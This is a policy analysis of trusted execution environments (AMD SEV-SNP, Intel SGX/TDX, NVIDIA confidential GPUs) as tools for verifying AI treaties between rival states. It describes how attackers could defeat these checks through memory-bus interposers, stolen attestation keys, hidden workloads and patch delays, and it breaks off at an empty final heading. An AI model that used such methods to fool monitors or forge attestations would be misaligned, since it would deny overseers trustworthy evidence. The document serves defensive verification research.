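# Hardware Vulnerabilities of Confidential Computing and the Limits of Software Fixes Against State-Level Attackers

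## What trusted execution environments promise and what AI verification would ask of them

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from everything else on the machine, including the operator's software. Confidential computing means running workloads inside TEEs, so that data are protected while a program is using them as well as on disk and in transit. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell it to cloud customers who want to rent a computer without trusting the owner's staff. Researchers who study international agreements on AI have proposed using the same hardware to let one state check what happens in another state's data centres.

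Suppose that two rival states have agreed to limit AI development. The first declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and says that the site only runs a fixed list of approved models for its users. The second wants proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) calls the first state the prover and the second the verifier, terms from computer security. The prover will not hand over its models, which are among the most valuable things it owns, or let foreigners read what its citizens and ministries type into them. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) adds that the verifier has secrets too. A test of whether a model could help with biological weapons may contain knowledge about them, and a prover that had seen the test could train its models to pass it. Arms control used to send human inspectors, who remember what they see. The two sides can instead write software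 that reports only a verdict, and both can read all of its code.

The case is less remote than it was a year ago. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month, according to Axios, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. A dialogue does not commit anyone to inspections, but a state gains little from a limit on pace if it cannot check whether its rival is complying, and Baker and colleagues expect states to refuse to hold back without such checks.

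### From a protected program to a signed report

One example of a trusted execution environment is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), which AMD builds into its server processors. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, explains how it works, starting with the hardware. A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor divides memory and processor time among them. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and anyone who controls it can read and change everything a virtual machine holds in memory. SEV-SNP makes a virtual machine confidential by blocking this access.

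The processor protects the virtual machine partly by isolating its memory. It keeps a table with one entry for every four-kilobyte page of physical memory, recording which virtual machine owns the page and the address that machine uses for it. Whenever the virtual machine accesses its private memory, the processor checks the entry and raises a fault if the owner or address does not match. The hypervisor still assigns the pages, but the virtual machine has to accept each one, and reassigning a page cancels that acceptance. If the prover's hypervisor swapped the page holding the list of approved models for a different page, the next access would fail, and the virtual machine could shut itself down.

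The memory controller encrypts data on their way from the chip to the memory modules, but data in the processor's registers and caches remain unencrypted. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates a key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. The hypervisor never holds the key. The cipher also uses the data's physical address, so ciphertext copied to another location decrypts to nonsense.

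Neither protection tells an outsider anything. For that the secure processor takes a measurement while it assembles the virtual machine. It uses a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the input changes. For each page *i* of the initial memory it computes

d(i) = H( d(i−1), H(content of page i), address, page type, permissions )

where H is the hash function SHA-384 and d(i−1) is the fingerprint of everything loaded so far. The last value in the chain is the launch measurement. One altered byte changes it, and so does loading the same pages in another order or at other addresses. In a typical set-up it covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the first small file system, the kernel's start-up options and the state in which the processor begins.

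The measurement does not cover what the machine later loads from disk or over the network. This is a serious gap for AI, because a large model is normally loaded after start-up. The measured code therefore has to check the model's fingerprint against the approved list before running it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how the company Tinfoil does this. The measured start-up options fix a configuration file, which the first program to run enforces before anything else happens. It is easy to make mistakes here, and when the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system, it put heavy emphasis on settings that affect a program's behaviour but are not included in its measurement.

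The last step is attestation. The secure processor issues a report of about one kilobyte when the virtual machine requests it. The report contains the launch measurement, the rules under which the machine started (such as whether debugging is off), the firmware and microcode versions, normally a chip identifier, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill with any data. The verifier can send a fresh random number and require it in those 64 bytes, which rules out an old report. The secure processor signs the report with an attestation key. The chip derives this key from secrets that AMD burned into it at manufacture and from the current firmware versions, so a firmware update produces a new key. One certificate ties the attestation key to an intermediate AMD key, and another ties the intermediate key to AMD's root key. The verifier should keep its own copy of the root key.

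A valid signature proves only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip. The verifier must also check that AMD has not revoked the key, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the random number and the measurement are the ones it expects. To know what measurement to expect, it needs to build the same software from source and get exactly the same bytes. An unpinned dependency, or a date that the compiler writes into the file, is enough to make the measurements differ.

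In the example, engineers from both states would review an inference program, which runs a finished model on users' requests. The program would load only models on the agreed list and would write a summary of each job to a log. The prover would run it inside TEEs across the data centre, and the verifier would receive the attestation reports and the log, but not the models or the users' text. Asad and colleagues caution that the measurement shows which program started, not whether it is free of bugs, and that a report issued at launch cannot show whether an intruder later broke into the virtual machine.

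### Four products

Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions), an early design, protects a single program, called an enclave. Its first versions had tight memory limits, and developers had to write software specially for it. Intel's later TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) protects a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain, so existing software can run with little or no change.

AMD's SEV-SNP also protects whole virtual machines and is the fourth version of the technology. The first encrypted all memory under one key, which helped against a stolen memory module but not against hostile software on the same server. The second gave each virtual machine its own key but left the processor's registers readable whenever the hypervisor took over. The third encrypted the registers, and SEV-SNP added the table of page owners. Asad and colleagues consider the general scheme much the same in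 TDX, differing mainly in naming and the firmware interface.

Most AI computation happens on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices with their own memory. NVIDIA offers a confidential computing mode on its H100 chip and newer generations. The GPU has its own identity key and attestation, and it exchanges encrypted data with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer, uses the H100 as its example of an accelerator with built-in support. In that approach, readable data exist only in the accelerator's private memory, and the accelerator switches off debugging and performance measurement while it computes. A verifier must then check two attestations, usually from two vendors, and confirm that they belong to the same job. Gloria Z describes the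 GPU side as less mature than the processor side.

Confidential computing is already useful between parties who want the arrangement to work. Harack describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without either side seeing the other's data. He thinks the method could now be used at scale for commercial models. But none of the participants had a reason to take a server apart and attack its hardware.

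### Whom the cloud customer trusts

Engineers design a security product against a threat model, which states who the attacker is and which attacks the design leaves out. SEV-SNP's threat model is narrow. Asad and colleagues treat the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the management software, other customers, and employees with administrator rights as hostile. They assume the hypervisor can rewrite address tables, inject interrupts, pause the virtual machine, and give it false information about its attached devices. The design is still supposed to prevent the hypervisor from reading the virtual machine's contents or changing them undetected.

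The customer does trust AMD to have put no backdoor into the silicon, to guard its root keys, and to supply secure processor firmware with no exploitable flaw. The customer also trusts whoever houses the running machine to leave the hardware alone. The threat model excludes attacks that tap the connection between processor and memory, disturb the chip's voltage or open its package. Researchers have demonstrated several such attacks, and Asad and colleagues regard those demonstrations as confirming that the threat model should exclude physical attacks.

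The primer openly acknowledges that this arrangement is odd, because the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building. The customer therefore distrusts the company's software operations but trusts it to keep the servers physically secure. For commercial use, that is reasonable enough. A careless or bribed administrator is an everyday risk, while cameras and locked cages deter technicians from tampering with the hardware. A large cloud company that attacked its own customers' servers would risk losing its business if it were caught.

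Some descriptions of the technology go beyond these limits. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in the American research organisation's security guide, repeats a digital-asset storage firm's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. The threat model set out by Asad and colleagues contradicts this. SEV-SNP does treat the memory modules and the wires leading to them as untrusted, which is why AMD encrypts the data they carry. This encryption protects data on a stolen memory module, which is a weaker guarantee than protection from an owner who alters the traffic while the machine is running.

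### The same machine under a treaty

Under a treaty, the prover owns the building where the servers are kept, employs the guards, and can keep a server in a laboratory for as long as it likes. It can also buy more chips of the same model, practice the attack on them even if that destroys them, and touch the monitored machines only when the method works. No contract or reputation with customers restrains it, and if the violation matters enough, the cost of the equipment hardly matters.

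Trust in the vendor also changes, and differently for each side. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. A Chinese verifier checking an attestation from a data centre in Virginia would have to believe that the American government had never asked any of them for help. An American verifier checking the same chips in a Chinese data centre would worry less about the vendor and far more about the host attacking the chips in a laboratory. If the Chinese site used Chinese chips, the American verifier would have both worries. Gloria Z concludes that states would probably not accept exclusive reliance on vendors from one country.

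Some exclusions in the commercial threat model become more serious in treaty verification, but the exclusion of availability does not. SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, so the hypervisor can stop a virtual machine at any time or refuse to deliver its report. For a cloud customer, that means an outage. Under a treaty, the parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation or define it as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues point out with reference to nuclear non-proliferation. A prover therefore gains little by withholding a report and has more reason to produce one that looks right.

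AI verification also uses the TEE for a different purpose. A cloud customer uses it to keep data secret from the operator, but a prover that runs its own models in its own building is the operator, so the verifier mainly needs the signed report to be true. Secrecy still matters because an attacker who can read or alter protected memory may be able to change the program after its measurement or obtain keys that the system depends on. It also matters directly if the verifier sends secret tests to the prover's machines.

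Harack, who favours starting with confidential computing, writes that it would be foolhardy to bet against a country like the United States or China if it tried hard to break the current versions. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues base one of their two verification schemes on confidential computing. The scheme also requires both sides to inspect all the hardware involved and then monitor it continuously, so that nobody can bypass the system by physical means, which is a large requirement that no cloud customer makes.

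### How strong an attacker

Calling the attacker "a state" is too vague, because most of what states do in cyberspace is routine. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a level of security that would probably stop such attackers from stealing the numbers that make up a trained model.

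| Category | Attackers |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random |
| OC2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts, and capable groups on low-priority work |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies on standard operations, of which the top countries can run more than 100 a year |
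| OC5 | The most capable institutions in the world on their top-priority operations |

The same agency can appear in either of the last two rows, depending on how much the target matters to it. RAND's definition of OC5 allows for an effort comparable to that of about a thousand experts. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal for defending AI data centres against this category, describes such attackers as institutions with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. A government that had decided to break a major AI treaty in secret would surely give the job that kind of priority, so OC5 is the right category for a state-level attacker in this setting. Evidence that a TEE withstands OC3 or even OC4 attacks would not show that it can withstand such an attacker.

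RAND wrote the scale with thieves in mind, so it fits a treaty imperfectly. Unlike a thief, who has to break in, the prover already has physical access to the hardware and may replace any part of it, so OC5 understates the problem in this respect. But a prover hiding a large training run must sustain the deception across many chips for months, whereas a thief needs to succeed only once. This difficulty helps the verifier less if the prover can reuse one stolen secret on all the chips instead of having to defeat each one separately.

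RAND's requirements for its two highest security levels already exceeded what commercial products promise. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, a TEE that guards model weights needs protection against physical attack, a key that is generated inside the TEE and never leaves it, and audited, signed code. SEV-SNP does not cover the first requirement. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the same five categories to protecting research ideas and expect that some measures at the top two levels may be unachievable without government help.

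### Accurate, permitted and complete

Even against a weaker opponent, a verifier would learn only part of what it needs to know from a signed report. Baker and colleagues start from declarations, in which the prover reports its large computing clusters and what it uses them for. By "large" they mean thousands of AI chips working for several months. They identify three ways a prover could cheat. It could lie about a declared use. It could describe the use truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks the rules, for example by openly offering the public a model that never received the required approval. It could also leave a use out of the declarations. Gloria Z calls the corresponding goals accuracy, policy-adherence and completeness.

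To make the record accurate, the attested program can log every job as a statement that a given server, at a given time, ran model M on data X and produced output Y. The log holds hashes of the model and the data, which serve as cryptographic commitments. The hashes reveal nothing useful by themselves, but they fix the contents, so the prover cannot substitute a more innocent model when the verifier later picks a job and asks for a rerun. If the TEE is sound, the verifier knows that the log came from the agreed program and that nobody edited its entries on the way out.

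Whether a workload follows the rules depends on the program and the model. The states could write the rule into the attested code, so that every request passes through a safety filter before it reaches the model. Or the verifier could run its own tests on the declared model inside a TEE and take away only the scores. In both cases, someone must first decide what the filter or test should look for, which attestation cannot determine. Baker and colleagues stress that a model can stay under a limit on computation or on a test score and still fail to meet the policy goal behind the limit.

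TEEs help least with completeness. An attestation report from SEV-SNP describes only one virtual machine. The hypervisor can run a forbidden workload in a second one on the same server, and the isolation that protects users' privacy also prevents the first virtual machine from detecting it. Gloria Z calculates that if 10,000 GPUs each perform 10^15 operations per second and one per cent of that capacity goes undeclared, the hidden share is 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, it would take 10^7 seconds, or a little under four months, to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI. She calls the calculation rough, and real chips do not run at full speed all the time. Even so, it shows that accounting for 99 per cent of a large data centre's computing capacity is not enough.

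Requiring every chip to attest to everything it does would narrow this gap at declared sites but do nothing about undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues therefore split completeness into two tasks, accounting for all use of the known clusters and finding the hidden ones. They put the overall chance of catching a violation at roughly the chance for the weakest task, because a prover who wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to be caught. If every declared server had a flawless TEE, that prover would use undeclared chips.

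## Three positions on relying on trusted execution environments

A signed report from a TEE can help a verifier check declared sites, but people who work on AI verification disagree about how much the verifier should rely on it. Some think commercial chips can do much of the verification if their makers keep patching them and both states guard them. Others think the verifier should rely mainly on evidence from outside the chip, gathered through records of network traffic, repeated computations and inspections. Still others think a treaty this important needs hardware designed for it from the start.

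Few people involved hold only one of these views. Harack and colleagues support both guarded commercial chips and network records, but doubt that new mechanisms inside AI chips could arrive quickly or gain acceptance. Gloria Z defends commercial TEEs but also wants open hardware to replace the closed designs that TEEs run on today.

### Patch the chips and guard them

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that reads encrypted traffic on current servers using an interposer, a small circuit board placed between processor and memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, states that the company plans no mitigations, for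 the same reason.

This can be read as a division of labour, although it sounds like a refusal to help. Asad and colleagues hold that such attacks "confirm rather than refute" the exclusion. They reason that an attack that requires attaching a circuit board to the server does not defeat SEV-SNP, but shows why somebody must guard the server. They add that resisting physical attack takes a different and much more expensive kind of defence, which the company housing the hardware generally provides.

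This is a fair account of what AMD sells. Under a treaty, however, leaving physical defence to the host would mean relying on the party being checked to protect the evidence. The argument applies to a treaty only if someone else helps with that defence.

Harack and colleagues want both states to rely on trusted execution environments. In their scheme, the confidential computing features of the prover's chips produce cryptographic commitments to the code, models and data used in each job. The two states also jointly build, maintain and secure another data centre on neutral ground. The prover encrypts the underlying data and sends it there, and the commitments prove that it has sent the right data. The verifier's secret tests then run on the data inside that centre, and only the verdict leaves it.

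According to one of their footnotes, only the neutral centre strictly needs confidential computing, because the prover's own machines could produce their commitments in another way. This greatly reduces the scheme's demands on the chips. The neutral centre would presumably hold far fewer machines than the sites it checks, and neither state could take one of its machines to a laboratory unobserved. TEEs would then be used for something close to the purpose vendors sell them for.

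For machines that stay with the prover, Harack and colleagues suggest challenging the chips frequently. If a chip must use its own secret key to answer a new cryptographic challenge from the verifier every few seconds, the prover will struggle to remove or alter the chip unnoticed. This method fails if the prover has already copied the key, so they also suggest that both sides verify the supply chain and that inspectors be present when the chips are installed.

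Gloria Z adds an economic argument. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have built AI services that use TEEs to hide users' requests from the companies themselves. The user's app checks an attestation report before it sends anything, much as a treaty auditor would check one. To make such a service credible, a company has to let outsiders find out what the measured software does, extend protection across several chips when a model is too large for one, and do both without revealing its proprietary techniques. A verifier needs all of this too, and paying customers give the companies a reason to build it. She thinks it would be much easier to add a verification checklist to a product that already sells than to persuade companies to install compliance equipment that earns them nothing.

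Harack and colleagues concede that confidential computing may not be robust enough for agreements between states, since a capable state might find flaws in it and use them to steal data or corrupt the checks. They also note that NVIDIA did not intend the confidential mode of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Gloria Z concedes that today's TEEs are unacceptably vulnerable in a treaty setting, but she describes their security problems as "numerous and fixable" and expects years of adversarial testing to build confidence in TEEs.

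She also admits that a company gains little from making its service withstand extreme adversaries, which limits her economic argument. Customers may well pay for software they can audit, but few are asking for protection against the owner of the building where it runs. The vendors' replies to TEE.fail are consistent with their knowing this.

### Check the work from outside

Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, starts from the problem that trust in a TEE depends on a single chain ending with the chip's manufacturer, which patches and guards do not change. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to believe that a commercial vendor can resist foreign governments, let alone its own. Examining the chip would not settle the matter, because researchers have shown how to hide sabotage in one without adding or moving any component. Arms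 control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust and, in Cankaya's account, failed at anything beyond extremely simple circuits.

The paper therefore urges the field to stop giving priority to processors that two rival states can both trust. Instead, devices on the network cables would record fingerprints of the traffic entering and leaving groups of AI servers. The verifier would later pick jobs at random, and each side would recompute them on machines it trusts. The approach works with AI chips that are already installed. Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy in weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet measured a working system against these design targets.

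The argument also depends on a view of the cheater, which Cankaya takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary wants to break the rules but also wants to remain a respected member of the agreement. Such a state holds back when

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

Unlike a company protecting its secrets, which has to stop every intruder, a treaty verifier only has to catch a cheating state once. It can therefore check a random sample of jobs. If a fraction p of the recorded jobs is false and the verifier recomputes n of them, the chance of finding at least one false job is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If one job in a thousand is false, a thousand checks have a 63 per cent chance of catching the prover, and three thousand have a 95 per cent chance, however large the data centre is. But the formula only covers recorded jobs, so a prover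 that can move data past the recording devices can keep its forbidden work out of the sample.

Harack and colleagues propose a version of this approach as an alternative to confidential computing on the prover's chips. Network hardware would make the commitments, and inspection and monitoring would establish that no unrecorded connection exists. They write that these commitments can, in theory, be as credible as those from a TEE. The devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two states could build them together or choose designs simple enough to test afterwards. They think the devices might be ready after as little as several months of focused work, but say the difficulty, cost and time of deploying the scheme at scale remain open questions.

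The two network schemes differ in their last step. Harack and colleagues still use confidential computing in the neutral data centre, where the prover's data and the verifier's tests are brought together, so a verifier that gave up on TEEs in the prover's server halls could still rely on them for the verdict. Cankaya would put separate machines, each trusted by a different party, in an isolated room at the prover's site and release a result only when the machines agree.

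Cankaya acknowledges that the system requires physical security, including access controls, cameras, sensors and perhaps vetted guards, and that each side must still have processors it trusts. The prover might smuggle data out by radio or through the power lines, and Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. When a recomputed job does not match the record, the cause could be cheating or a stray cosmic ray, so the parties need an agreed way to find out which. Cankaya calls the paper's threat model under-developed and asks security experts to correct it.

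No one has built the complete network verification system, which makes it hard to compare with TEEs. Commercial TEEs have a long list of known flaws partly because researchers have attacked them for years. Network verification has had far less of this attention, so its shorter list of known flaws is weak evidence that it is safer.

### Build the hardware first

Guarded chips and network records both require people to monitor many machines for as long as the treaty lasts. Millions of AI chips already exist, and Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect all of them fully and frequently. Hardware that stayed secure even against its owner would remove much of this burden.

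*Interim Report: Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie et al., 2024) sets out the best-known proposal of this kind, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). Harack and colleagues describe the design as a computing element combined with a tamper-resistant enclosure. The AI chip inside can remain a fast, untrusted commercial product because both states verify the hardware around it. If the enclosure were strong enough, the states could do without outside monitoring.

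The case for new hardware also rests on doubts about existing hardware. Harack and colleagues cite O'Gara and colleagues' *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) on the limited ability of TEEs and security modules to withstand sophisticated attacks. If that limit comes from the design, patching will not remove it or make a chip built to resist hostile software also resist a hostile owner.

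Gloria Z reaches a similar conclusion by arguing for transparency. States that distrust one another can already rely on the same encryption methods and the same Linux kernel because anyone can study them, and she wants security hardware to be just as open. Projects such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square develop open chip designs, and some of these have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. She concedes that manufacturing and supply chains are still quite opaque. A verifier could therefore confirm that a published design is sound without knowing whether the installed chip follows it.

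The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a precedent for starting early. The United States needed to know that missiles leaving a particular Soviet plant complied with the treaty, without learning more than the Soviet Union would accept. Harack and colleagues credit the treaty's success to verification hardware made for this purpose, and note that development began years before the signing.

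Even so, they are sceptical about adding new mechanisms to AI chips. Companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei might have to participate actively. Checking that a mechanism had no hidden purpose would mean opening chip design and production to foreigners, which the companies and their governments would resist. The new chips would then take several years to make up a meaningful part of the world's AI computing capacity. Harack and colleagues see no obvious solution to these problems.

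Their objections apply less strongly to flexHEG, which puts the trusted parts around the AI chip. Their doubts about flexHEG concern the strength of the enclosure. They describe enclosures that need no outside monitoring as more speculative than monitored ones, and they consider tamper resistance very difficult against a state that will spend heavily to break it.

The network recorders that Harack and colleagues favour would also be new, narrow-purpose hardware. So the disagreement is more about how much new devices must withstand when nobody is watching them than about whether to design them.

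### Questions that divide the positions

Much depends on whether engineers can repair chips that are already in use, and AMD's record gives some support to both answers. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declines to fix an attack that requires access to the motherboard, again because it falls outside the threat model. AMD also considered the attack described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which requires physical access, out of scope, but it released firmware fixes in December 2025. Asad and colleagues add that current firmware checks for a type of memory aliasing when the server starts and includes the result in the attestation. Firmware can therefore remedy some physical weaknesses. Where AMD has declined to issue a fix, it is unclear whether it could not provide one or did not consider one worthwhile.

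People also disagree about what possession of the machine allows. The prover runs the hypervisor and can attack from there without touching the hardware or entering the room. AMD's *SNPeek* describes a set of side channels open to a malicious hypervisor as known behaviour outside the company's threat model, while pointing to newer processors with added protections. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a 2026 attack that used motherboard firmware, which AMD already treats as hostile in its threat model. A camera would show nothing unusual in either case. Supporters of guarded chips therefore need patches to stop software attacks, even if the guards do their work perfectly.

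Asad and colleagues acknowledge that researchers combined firmware flaws to extract the root attestation secret from first-generation SEV-SNP processors, which made it possible to forge attestation reports for those processors. GPU attestation may also be vulnerable. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that their attack also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because that attestation relies on a confidential virtual machine as its anchor of trust.

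Gloria Z points out that anyone able to certify keys on a vendor's behalf could in principle produce a valid report for any software without having a chip. She counts this among the problems with no settled solution. Inspectors in the prover's data centre could not see it happen. Cankaya's scheme avoids relying on a foreign vendor's signature, but each state must then be confident in its own suppliers. Purpose-built hardware with signing keys would face the same problem unless the states could agree on who creates and certifies those keys.

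A verifier may be able to tolerate many of these flaws if outside checks can compensate for a weak chip. Harack and colleagues suggest running confidential computing and network recording side by side, so that a cheater would have to defeat mechanisms with different roots of trust. How much protection this adds depends on whether one failure can defeat both. The combination would help against a stolen attestation key, for example, because the network recorders do not depend on it. It would help less against a prover that had found a way past the guards, since both mechanisms rely on the same physical inspection and monitoring.

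The remaining question is whether states can build better hardware and inspect it in time. Chips that are harder to tamper with also tend to be harder to inspect. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, which makes it hard to modify, but Harack and colleagues know of no way to image it without destroying it. Even a verifier that destroyed dozens of chips could not prove that the rest were identical. A simple chip made with old technology is easier to inspect, but they warn that relatively unsophisticated attackers might succeed against it. A new mechanism inside the chip would not help verify the millions already installed, so a treaty signed before those chips wore out would need another way to check them.

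## What can and cannot be changed in a chip after it is sold

A policy of guarding and patching commercial chips only works if somebody can patch them. A chip's maker can fix some flaws after sale, because much of what a processor does depends on code that the maker can replace. But some parts cannot be changed after the chip leaves the factory, and attestation depends on several of them.

| Layer | Can it change after sale? | Who can change it | What a change costs |
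|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed logic, such as the memory-encryption engine | No | Nobody | A new chip design and new machines |
| Read-only boot code | Usually not, though other code can sometimes block the way to a flaw | Nobody | New chips, or a workaround that leaves the flaw in place |
| Fused keys | No | Nobody, though a verifier can stop accepting the chip | A replacement processor |
| Microcode | In part | The chip's maker, which signs each update | Usually a restart, sometimes slower execution |
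| Security-processor firmware | Yes | The chip's maker | A restart and new attestation credentials |
| Vendor security modules | Yes | The chip's maker | A new release, which verifiers must learn to expect |
| Motherboard firmware (BIOS) | Yes | The board or server maker | Tests on every product, a restart and some risk to the board |
| Guest software | Yes | Its developers; under a treaty, both states | A fresh review and a new measurement, sometimes slower code |

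Vendor security modules are small programs that the chip maker writes and signs. SGX has a quoting enclave, which signs attestation reports for other enclaves, and TDX has a module that manages protected virtual machines. Microcode and security-processor firmware usually reach a server inside a BIOS update, so a slow board maker delays both. In every row where a change is possible, the machine's owner still has to install it.

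Developers can protect against some hardware weaknesses by changing their own code. *SoK* (better known as SGX.Fail), by Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, sorts the published attacks on SGX by who has to respond. If an attacker learns a secret by watching which memory addresses a program touches, the developer can rewrite the program so that those addresses no longer depend on the secret. If the processor leaks the contents of the enclave's memory, the developer generally has to wait for Intel.

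### What a microcode update does

A processor carries out simple instructions directly in its circuits and runs more complicated ones as short built-in programs called microcode. *The Angry Path to Zen*, a talk published by the Chaos Computer Club, explains that these programs can branch and call subroutines, all within what a programmer sees as one instruction. AMD's processors have accepted microcode updates since at least 2003.

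The built-in microcode is read-only, but the processor has a small patch memory. When the machine starts, the BIOS or operating system sends the processor a signed update file. The processor checks the signature, copies the new code into the patch memory and sets triggers at chosen points in the built-in microcode. When execution reaches a trigger, the processor switches to the new code. The patch memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the machine must reload the update at every start.

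In *Pentium II Microcode*, Bosch (2020) gives a harmless example from an old Intel chip. His patch intercepts the instruction that programs use to identify the processor and returns a different name. Intel has used updates in a similar way to defend SGX. Van Schaik and colleagues describe updates that clear caches and internal buffers when a program leaves an enclave, make processor cores take turns using a shared buffer, or block software from changing the processor's voltage.

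All of these updates rearrange things the chip could already do. No update could deliver the defence in *KingsGuard* (Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues, 2026), which adds circuits that label sensitive data, follow the labels through every computation and stop labelled data from leaving the enclave without permission. These circuits increased the test processor's hardware area by 10.8 per cent. Updates also cannot change the method of memory encryption, because the encryption engines sit in the memory controllers and not in the cores that run microcode. If an engine uses deterministic encryption, so that the same data at the same address under the same key always give the same ciphertext, it will still do so after a microcode update.

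### How a chip regains trust

Suppose researchers find a way to steal attestation keys from a processor. A patch fixes the vulnerability, but a remote verifier cannot tell whether the owner has installed it, and someone may have stolen a key beforehand. Trusted computing base (TCB) recovery addresses both problems. The TCB is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold.

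The maker first releases corrected microcode or firmware with a higher security version number. When the machine next starts, the chip uses that number to compute its keys. Intel (2020) describes the calculation for its management engine, a separate controller in the chipset, in a white paper. In simplified form it is

key = HMAC-SHA256( chipset key, purpose of the key, version number )

HMAC-SHA256 is a hash function that also takes a secret. The secret here is the chipset key, a random number that Intel burned into the chip's fuses. A higher version number gives different keys, and an attacker who has only the old keys cannot work out the new ones.

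The updated machine then needs new credentials. Intel's management engine uses one of its new keys to obtain a new attestation key from an Intel server. An AMD chip, which derives its own attestation key, only needs a new certificate from AMD.

The last step is for the verifier to refuse reports from the old version. Until it does, the repair doesn't protect it, because the old attestation key still makes valid signatures. For many SGX machines, Intel's attestation service returned a status with each report, which was TRUSTED if the machine had fixes for all known flaws and GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE if it lacked at least one. With SEV-SNP, the verifier can compare the version numbers in the report with the minimum in AMD's security bulletin.

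The whole procedure depends on keeping the root secret, the chipset key, from attackers. Intel's boot code erases and locks this key before any firmware runs, so a later firmware flaw exposes at most the keys derived from it. Anyone who obtains the chipset key can derive the keys for any version number, including one Intel has not released yet, so a patch cannot restore security.

### Machines that stayed trusted

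Van Schaik and colleagues measured how long fixes for SGX took to arrive. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers, identified about 173,000 microcode updates inside them, and looked for the fixes to six well-known flaws. The median delay between public disclosure and an available fix ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and the typical manufacturer took 52 days. The researchers assumed that every product that could get a fix had one by the end of the survey, and the delays do not include the time owners took to install it. The researchers contrast these delays with an earlier study of ordinary software, in which developers had a fix ready by the day of disclosure for 78.8 per cent of vulnerabilities.

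Operating systems could deliver microcode faster, and Microsoft shipped three of the six fixes within a week. But these SGX machines computed their keys before the operating system started, so a microcode update loaded by the operating system fixed the vulnerability but left the version number unchanged, and the machine still failed attestation. Intel has since introduced a way for newer SGX platforms to update the number while running.

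Intel's own delay was more worrying. On 9 August 2022, Intel and outside researchers disclosed flaws that could expose enclave data. Two months later, vulnerable machines still received the status TRUSTED, and Intel did not plan to complete TCB recovery until 7 March 2023. After van Schaik and colleagues reported how they could exploit the delay, Intel moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some platforms and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

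The researchers had used the gap to break into the Secret Network, a blockchain that hides its users' transactions by processing them inside SGX enclaves. They bought a vulnerable server and registered it on the network. After it passed attestation, they extracted a 32-byte seed shared by every enclave on the network. The seed had not changed since the launch, so it could decrypt every private transaction ever made there, although the researchers decrypted only their own. The network later switched to a new seed, but this could not protect transactions already recorded under the old one.

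A verifier that strictly followed Intel's status would have accepted that server. By contrast, PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs, accepted machines that Intel had already marked as out of date, presumably because many customers would never update their BIOS. A treaty could forbid such leniency, and a data centre with a few server models and a professional staff could be expected to patch faster than the owners of home computers. But the verifier would still depend on the vendor to announce a flaw and raise the required version.

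### When the flaw was in the repair mechanism

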